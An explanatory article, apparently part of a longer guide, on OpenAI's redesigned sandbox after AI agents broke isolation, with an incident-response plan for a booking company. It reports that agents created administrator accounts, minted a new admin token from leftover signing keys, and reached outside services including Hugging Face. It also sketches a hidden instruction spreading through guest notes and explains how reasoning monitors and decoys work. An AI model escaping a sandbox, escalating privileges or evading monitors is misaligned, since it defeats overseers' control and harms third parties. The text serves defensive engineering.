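OpenAI's redesign assumes that any single part may fail. According to OpenAI's technical report, it has five main elements:

- High-risk code has to run in virtual machines.
- Two separate network controls limit where that code can connect, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of servers.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share. It has removed Artifactory from this environment altogether.
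- Automated tests, increasingly run by OpenAI's own models, try to break the isolation, and decoys raise an alarm if an agent touches them.
- Monitoring should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they have to pause the run.

Some of this, including the tools for stopping runs across the whole company, was unfinished when OpenAI published the report in August. The changes have also caused delays, and OpenAI said that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

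The company also says its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company had used the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this behaviour, so they may be worse at detecting unfamiliar problems.

The two network controls help most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each is broken 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are broken 0.01% of the time. If one failure in ten has a cause that breaks both, such as a mistake in a shared configuration file, both are broken about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as often.

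The booking company can use the network rule around each VM as one control and a firewall in its cloud account as the other. The two should have separate configuration files and separate administrator credentials. An engineer can test them in staging by switching off the first and checking that the second still blocks a forbidden request, then doing the reverse. If the company only ever tests them together, one could be broken for months without anyone noticing, because the other would still block the request.

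The company also has to look for its own equivalents of the package service, which are any places where one task can leave something that another will read. In the bookings database, for example, a hidden instruction could make the agent copy the instruction into other guests' notes, where later tasks would read it. The task token prevents most of this by limiting writes to one booking, and a broker that accepts only room counts and dates for those writes prevents the agent from storing an instruction there.

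### The order of a response

A false alarm only briefly delays a few of the booking company's tasks, so the person on call should be able to stop every task without asking permission. The company should decide in advance who can approve a restart. OpenAI's two 30-minute periods could add up to an hour, three times as long as a booking task, so the harness should stop the suspicious task automatically and leave a person to decide about the others.

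If the alarm is real, the company works through six steps. Different people can handle some of them at the same time.

1. **Stop the runs.** The harness pauses all the running VMs and starts no new tasks. It shouldn't delete the VMs, as it would after an ordinary task, because their memory and files are evidence. Someone also has to stop any queued work that the agent started elsewhere.
2. **Cut the network.** An engineer blocks all traffic from the VMs, using a control outside them, and disconnects any service they shared. OpenAI initially denied all outbound access to its research containers and blocked their access to the package service.
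3. **Revoke the tokens and whatever the agent created with them.** OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had made. Withdrawing tokens isn't enough if an agent has copied the key that signs them. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to make a new administrator token. The company has to replace such a key, along with every credential in the inventory that the agent could have read.
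4. **Preserve the logs.** Staff copy the logs and the paused VMs to an account that none of the affected systems can write to, before anyone rebuilds anything. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack and work out which credentials the agents had touched.
5. **Restore.** Engineers rebuild the affected machines from clean images and put back the old values of any booking the agent damaged. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes closing the route the attacker had used as well as rebuilding the machines. Before restarting the agent, the company should repeat all six tests and ask whether the same design would fail again through a different flaw, as OpenAI's did in July.
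6. **Notify the people affected.** This includes guests whose details may have leaked and, where the law requires it, the data protection regulator. If the agent reached another company's systems, that company needs to know as soon as the runs have stopped, because it may still be able to limit the damage. OpenAI (2026) says that its agents also used four accounts on four other services, and that it is notifying service owners directly. Hugging Face had less help at the start. By the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, The Decoder reports, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.
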